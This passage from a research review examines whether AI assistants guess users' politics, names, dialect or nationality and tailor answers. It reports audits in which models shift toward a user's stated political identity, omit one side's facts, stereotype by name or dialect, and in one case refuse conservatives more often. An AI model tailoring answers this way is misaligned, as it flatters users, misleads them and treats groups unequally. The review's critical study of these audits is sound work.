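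The models rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and guesses with higher ratings were more accurate. GPT-4o scored about 0.5, no better than chance, on the texts where its confidence was lowest, and above 0.8 where it was highest. An assistant could therefore guess only when its confidence is high, much as TargetSmart leaves people unclassified when their scores are unclear. But it would then have no guess for many users. On Reddit, where the writing is more casual, most ratings were low.

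It would also be guessing mainly about people who had more or less told it their politics. The study's "non-political" category is loose. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums by subject from their descriptions, and every forum it placed outside "Politics" counted as non-political, including FOXNEWS, Anarcho_Capitalism, climateskeptics and MarchAgainstNazis.

Lee and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier to remove political texts from half of the data. It tended to remove the texts the models had been most confident about. On the remaining Reddit text, GPT-4o scored 0.578 for a single text and 0.722 for a person's pooled texts. They concluded that the results were robust, which is fair in that both scores are still above chance. But the pooled score is clearly lower than the original 0.799, and some political talk probably remained because the classifier was rather inaccurate on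 Reddit.

The same test suggests that pooling works mainly because someone who writes a lot is more likely to have written something revealing. A majority vote over all of a person's remaining texts scored only 0.613, hardly better than a single text. If the texts were independent evidence, a vote over just eleven of them would be right about 70 percent of the time, and the average Reddit user had 23 before the filtering. The improvement to 0.722 came from counting only the minority of texts on which the model was most confident.

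### What a balanced sample of partisans leaves out

Everyone in the study was a fairly committed Democrat or Republican. The Debate.org users had chosen to state their party on a site for arguing with strangers, and the Reddit users had won approval in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their politics. Their politics may well be easier to guess than those of someone who votes every four years and pays little attention in between.

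The prompt also had no option for independents or people with mixed views, so the models would have assigned them a party. How many people this affects depends on who counts as independent or mixed. Only 3 percent of the panelists in the voter-file study leaned toward neither party, but someone who leans Democratic may still disagree with the party about abortion or taxes.

The sample was also split almost evenly between the parties, which few real groups of users are. Suppose a model correctly labels 65 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats, roughly what GPT-4o achieved from one text. In an evenly split group, 65 percent of its "Republican" labels are right. In a group of 100 college students, 80 of them Democrats, the model correctly labels 13 of the 20 Republicans but also labels 28 Democrats as Republican. Only 13 of its 41 "Republican" labels, or 32 percent, are then right.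 Labeling every student a Democrat without reading the text would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with the model's 65 percent. Even a model that was 80 percent accurate for each party would be wrong about half of the students it labeled Republican.

In principle, a system can combine the base rate with the text, as the assistant in the invented district did. But this requires information about which population the new user comes from, which an assistant used worldwide often lacks.

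This study differs from a cold start mainly in the amount and kind of text. A first message is a single short text, usually written to get something done. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula probably reveals little about someone's politics, while a loaded question about abortion can reveal a lot. Accuracy on first messages therefore depends on what share of them resemble the abortion question, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Staab and colleagues measured that share. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use because its simulated users talk with the system before asking it to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. By then, however, they have stated their views several times.

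### What labeled people say

Another way to check a guess is to show it to the person. Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, surveyed 963 American Facebook users in the fall of 2018 and directed them to a page listing the categories Facebook had assigned them for advertising. The categories included a political label, such as "liberal", "moderate" or "conservative", for 51 percent of users. Of those with a label, 73 percent said it described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27 percent said it was not very or not at all accurate.

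Facebook had much more information about people than an assistant has about a new user, including what they had posted, liked and shared, often over many years, and some of what they did on other websites. It still gave about half of them no political label, and more than a quarter of those it did label said the label was wrong. The test was also fairly lenient, since "somewhat accurate" counted as a success, but some people may have rejected a label that fit because they disliked having one at all.

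Among people with a label, 36 percent of self-described moderates called it inaccurate, compared with 25 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals. Moderates are also the people most likely to be missing from a sample of committed partisans, and an assistant that writes for one side or the other would serve many of them badly.

Hitlin and Rainie note that the label may matter little to advertisers, because they want to reach people who behave like liberals, whether or not those people call themselves liberal. This makes sense for selling a magazine subscription, where a poor match wastes one ad. An assistant that chose its arguments about abortion this way would be treating a user's resemblance to other people as evidence of what the user thinks.

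## What models say to an unknown user and to a political label

Even if an assistant can guess a user's politics, it may still give that user the same answer as everyone else. The simplest way to find out is to tell the model the user's politics directly. In this kind of audit, researchers change only a line about who is asking, and they leave it out of one version to represent an unmarked user. If the answers differ more between versions than they do when researchers repeat the same prompt, the line must be responsible.

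These audits test only the last of the three steps in Grundy's dialogue, in which the program changes its answer because of a view it has attributed to the user. Indirect cues, such as a name or a dialect, would also involve the earlier steps, so the audits can't show how models respond to them.

### Two audits from 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models with the American public on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They needed a measure that treats a near miss as better than a wide one, because "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. They chose the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one set of answers into another. When a model gives a single answer, this is just the average number of steps between that answer and the answers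 of the people in a group:

$$W=\sum_j s_j\,|j-k|$$

Here $k$ is the number of the model's answer and $s_j$ is the share of the group that chose answer $j$. In an invented example, a question has four answers, numbered from 1 (the most liberal) to 4 (the most conservative). Democrats split 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent across them, and Republicans split 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent. A model that answers 2 is on average 0.65 steps from Democrats and 1.1 steps from Republicans, so it counts as closer to Democrats.

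When the prompt gave no information about a group, models trained only on internet text came closest to the views of moderates. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, came closest to those of liberals. Santurkar and colleagues then added a group identity to the prompt, for example by telling the model to pretend to be a Democrat. This brought most models a little closer to that group's views, though pretending to be a Democrat is a different task from responding to a user who is one.

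*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) tested the effect of a political label. Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it to "tell me about" presidential candidates, senators and media outlets, 100 times each. The prompt didn't ask for a tailored answer. The descriptions were generally more positive about people and outlets on the user's own side, as scored by a program. They could also include different facts. One description of Donald Trump for a Democrat mentioned his two impeachments, and one for a Republican left them out. Lazovich chose these two because they were the least and most positive, so the usual difference may be much smaller. The experiment didn't include an unlabeled user, so it can't show which group's answers differed from the ones an unlabeled user would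 get.

### The same questions from three askers

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) included that missing version in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they gave three questionnaires to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questionnaires were the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test (a popular online quiz), 25 questions from Pew's political typology, and 1,540 questions from the surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They then repeated the first two questionnaires and the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, varying the line about the asker. They collected 30,990 responses in all.

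When the prompt included no line about the user, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the 500 divisive questions, 70 to 77 percent of each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The flaws of the Political Compass Test, which has been criticized as crude, don't explain this result. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on the test that a right-wing person would agree with and 20 that a left-wing person would, so a model that tended to agree with everything would have scored as right-wing.

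The researchers then put one sentence in front of each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. All six models were nearer to Republicans on most of the divisive questions, and all but GPT-4o moved from the left half of the Political Compass Test to the right half. When the researchers replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat", the share rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

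In this test, the default stance is much closer to what models tell a self-described progressive than to what they tell a self-described conservative. A conservative who mentions their politics therefore gets very different answers from one who doesn't, while a progressive gets fairly similar answers either way.

### How lopsided the shift is

Törnberg and Schimmel estimate that the shift toward Republicans was eight times the shift toward Democrats (0.081 versus 0.010 in Wasserstein distance, where 1 is the largest distance possible). The shift toward Republicans was larger in every model, but the ratio of eight is unreliable because the shift toward Democrats is so close to zero that a small change in it can change the ratio greatly. When they averaged four runs of each question instead of relying on one, the mean shift toward Democrats was zero. The gap is much smaller when measured by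 the share of questions, which moved by 28 to 62 percentage points with the conservative label and 10 to 17 with the progressive label.

The distance measure may hide some movement to the left. $W$ is smallest when the model gives the group's median answer, which is 2 for Democrats in the invented question. If a model switches from 2 to 1 for a progressive user, it moves left, but its measured distance from Democrats grows from 0.65 to 0.85.

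Models also have less room to shift toward Democrats. A model whose answers are already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions can move at most another 23 to 30 points in that direction, and the progressive label produced a shift of 10 to 17. The conservative label could shift answers by 70 to 77 points and shifted them by 28 to 62. The two shifts look much more alike as proportions of the available room, which makes it unlikely that models are many times more inclined to tailor their answers to Republicans.

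Törnberg and Schimmel accept the ceiling and think it supports their view that the models are accommodating the user. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80), and they reason that a model with settled convictions should have resisted. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on six models and because the starting point affects both measures, since a model that starts further left has further to move. If the models simply treated the sentence as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would, they would all end up in roughly the same place, and the ones that started furthest left would again have moved the most. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read that way, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that some of the shift probably comes from following instructions.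 Under either explanation, a user who only meant to introduce themselves gets the slanted answer.

### Whether a blank prompt implies a person

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a prompt with no information about the user still suggests a particular user to the model, and that the left lean is in substantial part an accommodation to that user. If so, every answer may be tailored to some assumed user.

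To test this, they asked each model to name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most divisive questions, and then to give its own. When the prompt said nothing about the asker, the models named the most typical Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the most typical Republican answer 11 percent of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87 percent of the time for the self-described progressive and 19 percent for the conservative. In a separate test, the models described who was probably asking. They described a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94 percent of 353 descriptions, and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91 percent.

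Models do not reliably describe their own workings, so Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies only as further behavior to be explained. The question also assumes that the asker wants to hear a particular answer. A model that has made no guess about the asker might name the answer it was about to give. Because its answers lean toward Democrats, this would produce a figure well above half.

The descriptions don't fit the theory very well either. The models also placed the supposed asker on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9, just below the midpoint of 4. Törnberg and Schimmel call this slightly left of center and note that people often think of academics as left-leaning. But placing the asker so near the middle doesn't obviously explain why the models would lean left. Perhaps they treat the Democratic answer as the correct one, which a neutral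 researcher would want to hear.

A better test is to replace the researcher with someone who is plainly not an academic. If the lean is there to please academics, it should then shrink. Törnberg and Schimmel tried this on the same 30 questions with "an ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a mailed survey. The student made no difference. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers away from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032, about 7 percent of the 0.469 shift for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 was an exception, as all three askers moved it noticeably to the right, but with only 30 questions and two runs of each, it is hard to know how much to make of one model's results.

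Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI also changed the results by no more than five percentage points in any model. A change this small would be expected whether the models had already assumed the asker was a researcher or had made no assumption and answered the same way regardless of who asked.

On this evidence, models can readily describe a likely asker when asked, and they associate multiple-choice questions with surveys. The evidence that the imagined researcher causes the political lean is much weaker, because most of the lean remains when the researcher is removed. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would vanish under a truly neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one. The evidence better supports their claim that a single score from a single prompt is a poor guide to what a model will tell users who have revealed their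 politics.

### Questionnaires, essays and ballots

The multiple-choice format, the clue that the models cited most often, is also the main reason to be careful with these numbers. Almost nobody asks an assistant to answer with a letter from A to D. The instructions rule out surveying the arguments, asking a clarifying question or politely refusing, and an assistant might well do any of these when a real user asks about abortion. A model could lean left whenever it has to pick a letter and still give every user a balanced essay.

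*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For questions with slanted wording, it collected both multiple-choice and free-text answers. In seven open models, the two kinds of answer fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6 percent of cases. A multiple-choice result is therefore a decent but far from perfect guide to what a model would write at length.

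They also gave eight of the models short biographies of the user, though only with multiple-choice questions. When the biography gave the user's ideology, the answers for liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, and both groups' answers moved away from those for a user with no biography. Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61) and GPT-6 Luna (0.68) had the smallest gaps, and both are newer than any model Törnberg and Schimmel tested. The biographies also gave the user's race, gender, age and education, which had very little effect. That seems about right, since these traits are poor predictors of how a person votes.

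Some users got no answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues dropped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this part of the study because it gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the prompts with biographies, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. An audit that compares only the answers given would miss this unequal treatment.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on international conflicts and found that stating the user's nationality changed the answers considerably but rarely shifted them consistently toward the user's country.

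The lean also depends on the kind of political question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' responses to two sets of Swiss political questions, neither of which included information about the asker. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views, with questions such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage. The second was a set of 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and the models voted on each after reading its official summary.

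On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models' results were similar to those in American audits. The models tended to agree more with parties further to the left, with an average correlation of −0.77 between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it. On the referendums the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties in or near the center. The models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to the Centre party on the referendums. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

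Barmettler favors the explanation that a referendum proposes a specific change, with its costs, and that models lean against change. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend a yes more often, so a model that tends to vote no will disagree with them more often even if it isn't right-wing. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it explains less about the other six models, which voted yes about as often as no.

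Other explanations remain open. The comparison covered only eight models (a ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98 percent of the main questions), and Smartvote has four possible answers where a ballot has two. Barmettler argues that the change of scale could lower agreement overall but could not reverse its direction. A more serious problem is that the models may remember the referendum results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side 97.9 percent of the time, and a model that remembered the results would agree most with whichever parties usually win, which in Switzerland may well be the center parties. Barmettler found no clear drop in agreement on referendums held after a model's release, but he had few of these to test.

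The label "leans left" may fit an assistant's answers about whether governments should do more for the climate but not its answers about a particular fuel tax. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result can also change with the language and version of the questionnaire.

### A label and an opinion

The prompts in the audits so far describe the kind of person asking but not that person's opinion on the question. Real users may reveal either or both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two and had models write short commentaries instead of picking lettered answers.

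The researchers started from 450 policy dilemmas on subjects such as taxes, immigration and surveillance, and made up a short news item for each with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers earn 20 percent more, and 12 percent of small businesses move away. Thirteen models commented on every item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a political identity, with a first-person opinion, and with both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the thirteen, then scored each commentary from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The effect of a political identity or an opinion is the difference between the score when it is included and the score for the same item with no information about the user.

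The identity alone moved all thirteen models toward the politics it suggested. Fu and colleagues call this identity a "bare" label, though it was a paragraph describing one of the nine groups in Pew's typology. The paragraph for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" described them as restrictive on abortion, in favor of military strength over diplomacy, and strongly supportive of Donald Trump. The prompt also stated that the analysis was for a user with this background. The models therefore had little need to stereotype, although they still had to infer what such a person would think about, say, the breakup of a technology company. The setup is closer to an assistant with a stored user profile than to one with only a single word to go on.

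The models that responded most to an identity tended to respond least to an opinion. Fu and colleagues measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its average shift for right-leaning users and its average shift for left-leaning ones:

| Model | Gap with an identity only | Gap with an opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

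The negative figure means that Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion, answering right-leaning users from the left and left-leaning users from the right. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to stated opinions and susceptibility to identity was −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi-K2.5 as highly resistant to sycophancy, even though a user's identity shifted its answers more than any other model's.

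The prompt may have contributed to this pattern. The models were asked to comment on a news article, with the user's opinion printed underneath, so a model could easily have taken the opinion as something to argue with. The identity was in the system prompt, which developers normally use for instructions, while the opinion was in the user's message. Fu and colleagues tested whether this placement mattered by swapping the positions, using 30 items and one model for each signal. Both effects remained, but a check on two models can't show whether the ranking of all thirteen would have stayed the same.

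When a user gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. Some of this gap is inevitable, because an identity and an opinion that point in opposite directions partly cancel out, and because the averages ignore the direction of each shift, so adding them counts random variation twice. But the combined effect was smaller than the sum even when both pointed the same way, probably because a commentary that already favors the user's side has little room to shift further. An identity therefore matters most when the user has not yet given an opinion, as at a cold start.

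The tilt is also harder to notice when it comes from the user's profile, because the answer is more likely to look balanced than when the user has stated an opinion. The scoring models flagged 18 percent of commentaries for treating one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, 30 percent when it had an identity, and 38 percent when it had an opinion. They flagged 9, 20 and 28 percent, respectively, for leaving out one side's facts.

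The most worrying results come from users whose opinion did not match their group. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right, giving a more conservative answer than they gave when they had no information about the user. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the three scoring models agreed with each other less when both the user's group and opinion were present, and their average correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 such commentaries.

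## Audits that vary the user's name, dialect, language or country

Users are more likely to reveal a first name, a way of writing, a language or a country than to describe their politics. Researchers can vary these cues just as they vary a political label, but the results are harder to interpret. A label such as "conservative Republican" roughly describes the user's views, while a name does not. If changing the name changes a political answer, either the model has inferred something about the user or something else in the prompt also changed.

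### Names in real requests

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, tested whether a chatbot treats the person typing fairly. Most earlier work on discrimination by AI concerned people whom a system judges, such as job applicants. The researchers collected 1.1 million first messages in English that people had sent to ChatGPT and had OpenAI's models answer them as if the user had one name or another. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, and a name was the most common single item in its memory.

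A model can give two different answers to the same message even when the name stays the same, so a single pair of answers proves little. One request in the study asked for project ideas for "ECE", an abbreviation used in both education and engineering. Suppose a model picks between the two meanings at random for everyone. In a quarter of pairs, a woman will get the education projects and a man the engineering ones, which looks like stereotyping. In another quarter it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

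$$H=P(\text{stereotype})-P(\text{reversed stereotype})$$

If the name has no effect, $H$ is zero. GPT-4o judged the pairs but was not told which answer had gone to whom. When the researchers had told it earlier, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype.

For gender, $H$ was below 0.1 percent on randomly chosen requests. It was higher on open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored above 2 percent. The other models averaged below 1 percent on each of the 66 tasks the study looked at separately. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

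These effects are small, but they are not just chance. Across tasks, stereotyped pairs were about ten times as common as reversed ones, but a model that ignored names would produce both equally often. Stereotyping was also about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, possibly because ChatGPT presented custom instructions to the model with a note that they were irrelevant to 99 percent of requests.

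Reinforcement learning seems to make a model's answers depend less on users' names, though it can also make the model agree with users more. On a set of tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, gender stereotyping was three to twelve times lower after this training than before it. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an explanation about adults and infants, and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes. The finished version answered 11 to both.

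Stereotyping by race was generally rarer than by gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But the automated judge was less reliable on race. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. A low measured rate of stereotyping for Hispanic users might therefore mean only that the judge failed to detect it.

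The audit provides little evidence about politics. None of its nine subject areas was political, and its main measure counts only differences that would be harmful stereotypes. If a model gave Emily a conservative answer on the fuel tax and Lakisha a liberal one, the pair would count only if the judge considered the difference a harmful stereotype. Swapping names also keeps the message the same, while people with different names often write about different things in different styles. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect how models respond to those differences.

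### What a name suggests about culture

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of guesses, including some that users might welcome. They had four open models answer questions about food, clothing and traditions from users with 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. Another model judged whether each answer favored the culture the name came from, based mainly on the first suggestion, and agreed with human annotators 91 percent of the time.

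Even without a name, the answers were slanted toward certain countries, such as the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. Pawar and colleagues subtracted this default slant from the slant they found with a name. On clothing, the average share of slanted answers rose from 0.1 percent without a name to 5 percent with one. Names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States had the largest effects. In some models, Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names made suggestions from the user's supposed country slightly less common than giving no name did.

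Guessing a user's country from their name can fail when the name is used in several countries. For users named Maria, 11.5 percent of answers leaned toward Mexico, 9 percent toward Italy and 0.8 percent toward Portugal, where the name is also common. For users named Mark, 10.1 percent leaned toward the United States and 1 percent toward Canada. For 92.5 percent of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada among the possible countries but chose another when they could name only one, a pattern Pawar and colleagues call flattening.

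Even an accurate guesser would produce some of this flattening. The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, so the best single guess about an English-speaking Mark is that he is American. But that guess is wrong for every Canadian Mark, just as the best guess was wrong for 16 voters in the invented district. An assistant could instead offer suggestions from several countries, or ask.

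Suggesting sushi to a user called Takashi does little harm if he dislikes it. The study did not test whether models also infer political or moral views from the culture they associate with a name. That second guess would be weaker than the first, as it is when a model guesses a user's view of the fuel tax from their party.

### Language

The language of a message can be stronger evidence of a user's background than their name, so Pawar and colleagues kept all their prompts in English. But the effects of language are harder to interpret than the effects of names, because translating a question changes much more than the evidence about who is asking.

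Suppose a chatbot refuses most questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answers them in English. The refusals might reflect a guess that the user supports Putin, or lives in Russia and could get into trouble. But there are other possible explanations that don't require any guess about the user. The developer may have set stricter rules for political questions in Russian, or the filter that catches risky questions may make more mistakes in that language. The model may also have learned from Russian texts that treat the subject differently from English ones.

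An audit can separate these explanations by varying the language and the user's stated identity independently. For example, it would include a question in Russian from someone who says they are British and a question in English from someone who says they are Russian. If refusals depend on the language regardless of stated identity, a guess about the user is unlikely to be the cause.

Existing comparisons suggest that naming a country and writing in its language affect a model's answers differently. Durmus and colleagues (2024), as described in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), found that asking a model to consider a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that population's views than asking in the country's language did. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) also treats a stated persona and the language of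 the prompt as separate influences on models' advice about personal relationships. If a model used language mainly to infer where the user came from, it should respond similarly to both cues.

*Poli-Bias* cites audits across languages in which some models gave accounts closer to official state positions. A model could do this without guessing anything about the user if much of the text available in a language comes from state media. The user would still get the state's account, so the effect can matter a great deal even without stereotyping. The user may also live outside that state, since a person writing in Russian may live in Kyiv, Riga or Brooklyn.

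### Country

A user may also state their nationality. *Poli-Bias* tested this with invented violations of international law, such as one country's forces bombing an apartment building in another. It presented each case as coming from "a law student", a law student from the accused country, or a law student from the attacked country. A judge model compared the answers, without information about who had asked, and assessed whether either was more favorable to the accused country.

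Each model's score is the share of pairs in which the answer moved toward the user's country minus the share in which it moved away. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.12 (21 percent toward, 9 percent away), which was the highest of the seven models' scores and the only statistically significant one. The others scored between 0.03 and 0.11. MiniMax-M2.7's answers moved toward the user's country in a third of the pairs, but away from it in almost a quarter.

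Much of the change was therefore unrelated to siding with the user. The answers also changed about as much when one of the two students gave no nationality. In a long legal analysis, a small difference in the prompt can change an early word, which can then change much of what follows. An audit that counted every difference as tailoring would have found a lot of it here.

This result is much weaker than the large shifts that explicit political labels produce. A likely reason is that users who give their nationality haven't stated an opinion. To please a law student from Iran, a model would have to guess what the student thinks of the Iranian government, and many law students are critical of their own government. The test also covered only users from countries in a conflict or dispute, who may have stronger feelings about it than most people.

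A user's location is different from their nationality, and it often should change the answer. To show that a model guesses people's views from where they live, an audit would need questions whose best answer is the same everywhere. It could use the question of whether abortion is morally wrong, but not whether it is legal, because laws differ by place.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Many audits use one cue, such as a name, to draw a conclusion about a group, such as "the model treats Black users differently". This assumes that any other cue to the same group would lead to the same conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts.

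They adapted questions from a set compiled by Kearney and colleagues (2025), who had studied whether signs of a person's identity in earlier conversations affect the answers that person gets. The questions were about whether to see a doctor for a symptom, what salary to request for a job, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2) had to reply with yes, no or a number.

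The researchers signaled the user's race to the model in one of four ways. Some prompts included a memory note with a first name, such as Tyrone, and others included a note that explicitly identified the user as, for example, a Black man. Other prompts placed a real person's earlier conversation before the question. To vary dialect, the researchers had a model rewrite the question in African American Vernacular English, which many but not all Black Americans speak, and a native speaker reviewed the rewritten questions.

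For each question $q$ and cue $c$, they calculated how far the cue moved the average answer from the answer without any cue:

$$d_c(q)=\bar{y}_c(q)-\bar{y}_0(q)$$

They then compared these shifts across thousands of questions. The correlation between two cues' shifts is close to 1 if the cues move the answers to the same questions in the same direction, and close to 0 if their effects are unrelated.

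| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Chat history and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different cue types, same race | 0.66 |
| Same cue type, Black and White users | 0.98 |

A name associated with Black Americans changed the answers in almost the same way as a name associated with White Americans, but a question written in dialect changed them rather differently. Much of the effect that audits find with names may come from the presence of a memory note, whatever name it contains.

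A correlation ignores constant differences, so the figure of 0.98 doesn't show that the models treated Black and White users equally. If a Black user's name lowered every recommended salary by $2,000 compared with a White user's, the two sets of shifts would still have a correlation of 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the two groups' average answers for each of the nine combinations of model and type of question. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favored Black users while another favored White users, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The same was true of gender, also in eight of the nine combinations.

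Two researchers could thus audit GPT-5.2's legal advice using different cues, measure its responses correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions about which race it favors. Their only mistake would be describing the model's response to a cue as its response to a group.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an audit using only one cue would get the direction of the difference wrong in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. These figures assume that the direction found with most cues is correct, which may not be true. Results from dialect and chat history, the cues most like what real users send, differed from the majority most often. Results from names rarely differed, but that may be only because names have little effect.

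### An effect without a guess

The cues also differed in how strongly they suggested a race to the models. When the researchers asked each model to guess whether the user was Black, White or unknown, an explicit statement usually worked and the other cues mostly did not:

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 guesses "Black" | GPT-5.2 guesses "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
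| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat history | under 2% | under 2% |

When the prompt contained no cue, Llama and OLMo guessed that nearly every user was White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". Some models therefore assign a race to users even without a cue, at least when asked to guess.

OLMo never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in any other model's. This suggests that a cue can affect an answer without the model inferring a trait, the first step in Grundy's chain. The model may just be responding to the wording. On a standard readability scale, the dialect questions scored as simpler than the originals, and prompts with a chat history as more complex. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and question type, even after controlling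 for the race that the cue signaled and the race that the model guessed.

Someone who gets worse medical advice because of their dialect is worse off whether the model guessed their race or reacted only to their grammar. But the difference matters for fixing the problem, because training a model not to guess race would not remove an effect caused by grammar alone.

### What a second comparison adds

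Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time, with seven models and six cues. The cues were a name or an explicit statement of age, gender or race, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and chat histories written by real people or by a language model. The correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, far above the 0.66 that Tonneau and colleagues found.

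The two results are compatible because Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues compared how the answers changed from those given without a cue. A high correlation between answers mostly reflects differences between the questions. For example, a model might recommend salaries of $80,000, $120,000 and $160,000 for three jobs without a cue. A name changes these to $81,000, $120,000 and $159,000, and a dialect changes them to $79,000, $120,000 and $161,000. The two sets of salaries have a correlation of 1 because the best-paid job stays the best paid, but the changes have a correlation of −1 because the cues move the salaries in opposite directions.

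Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue affects how many differences appear between groups. For each cue, they tested for significant differences by age, gender and race on eight kinds of question, making 24 comparisons. An explicit statement in the user's message produced differences in 20 of them, a real person's chat history in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1. Perhaps a model treats "I am a 27-year-old" as a request to consider the user's age, which would often be reasonable. If so, a test that relies on such statements will exaggerate how much an assistant tailors its answers to people who haven't mentioned their age.

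The chat histories are the closest of these cues to ordinary use. They produced differences in nine comparisons, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those. This study and Tonneau and colleagues' both took questions from Kearney and colleagues' set, so their agreement is somewhat less independent than it looks. However, Weeber and colleagues also used three other collections, and the choice of cue mattered there too.

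Two of their eight kinds of question were political. One was a set of 100 questions that a model could give a liberal or a conservative answer to, and the other was 166 requests for help with writing about political issues. These two showed the fewest differences between groups, with significant results in 3 of 18 combinations of cue and trait for each, compared with 11 for judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and 10 for medical advice. The differences on the political questions included more liberal answers for non-binary users.

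This fits the finding by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues that a user's race, gender, age and education barely affect political answers when the model is also given their ideology. Together, these studies suggest that models that respond strongly to a stated political identity respond much less to traits that merely correlate with one. But neither test rules out an effect of demographic cues. The writing requests were a small sample, and Weeber and colleagues tested only English questions and mostly American categories. They also didn't test dialect, the cue that behaved least like the others in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

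### Looking for the guess inside the model

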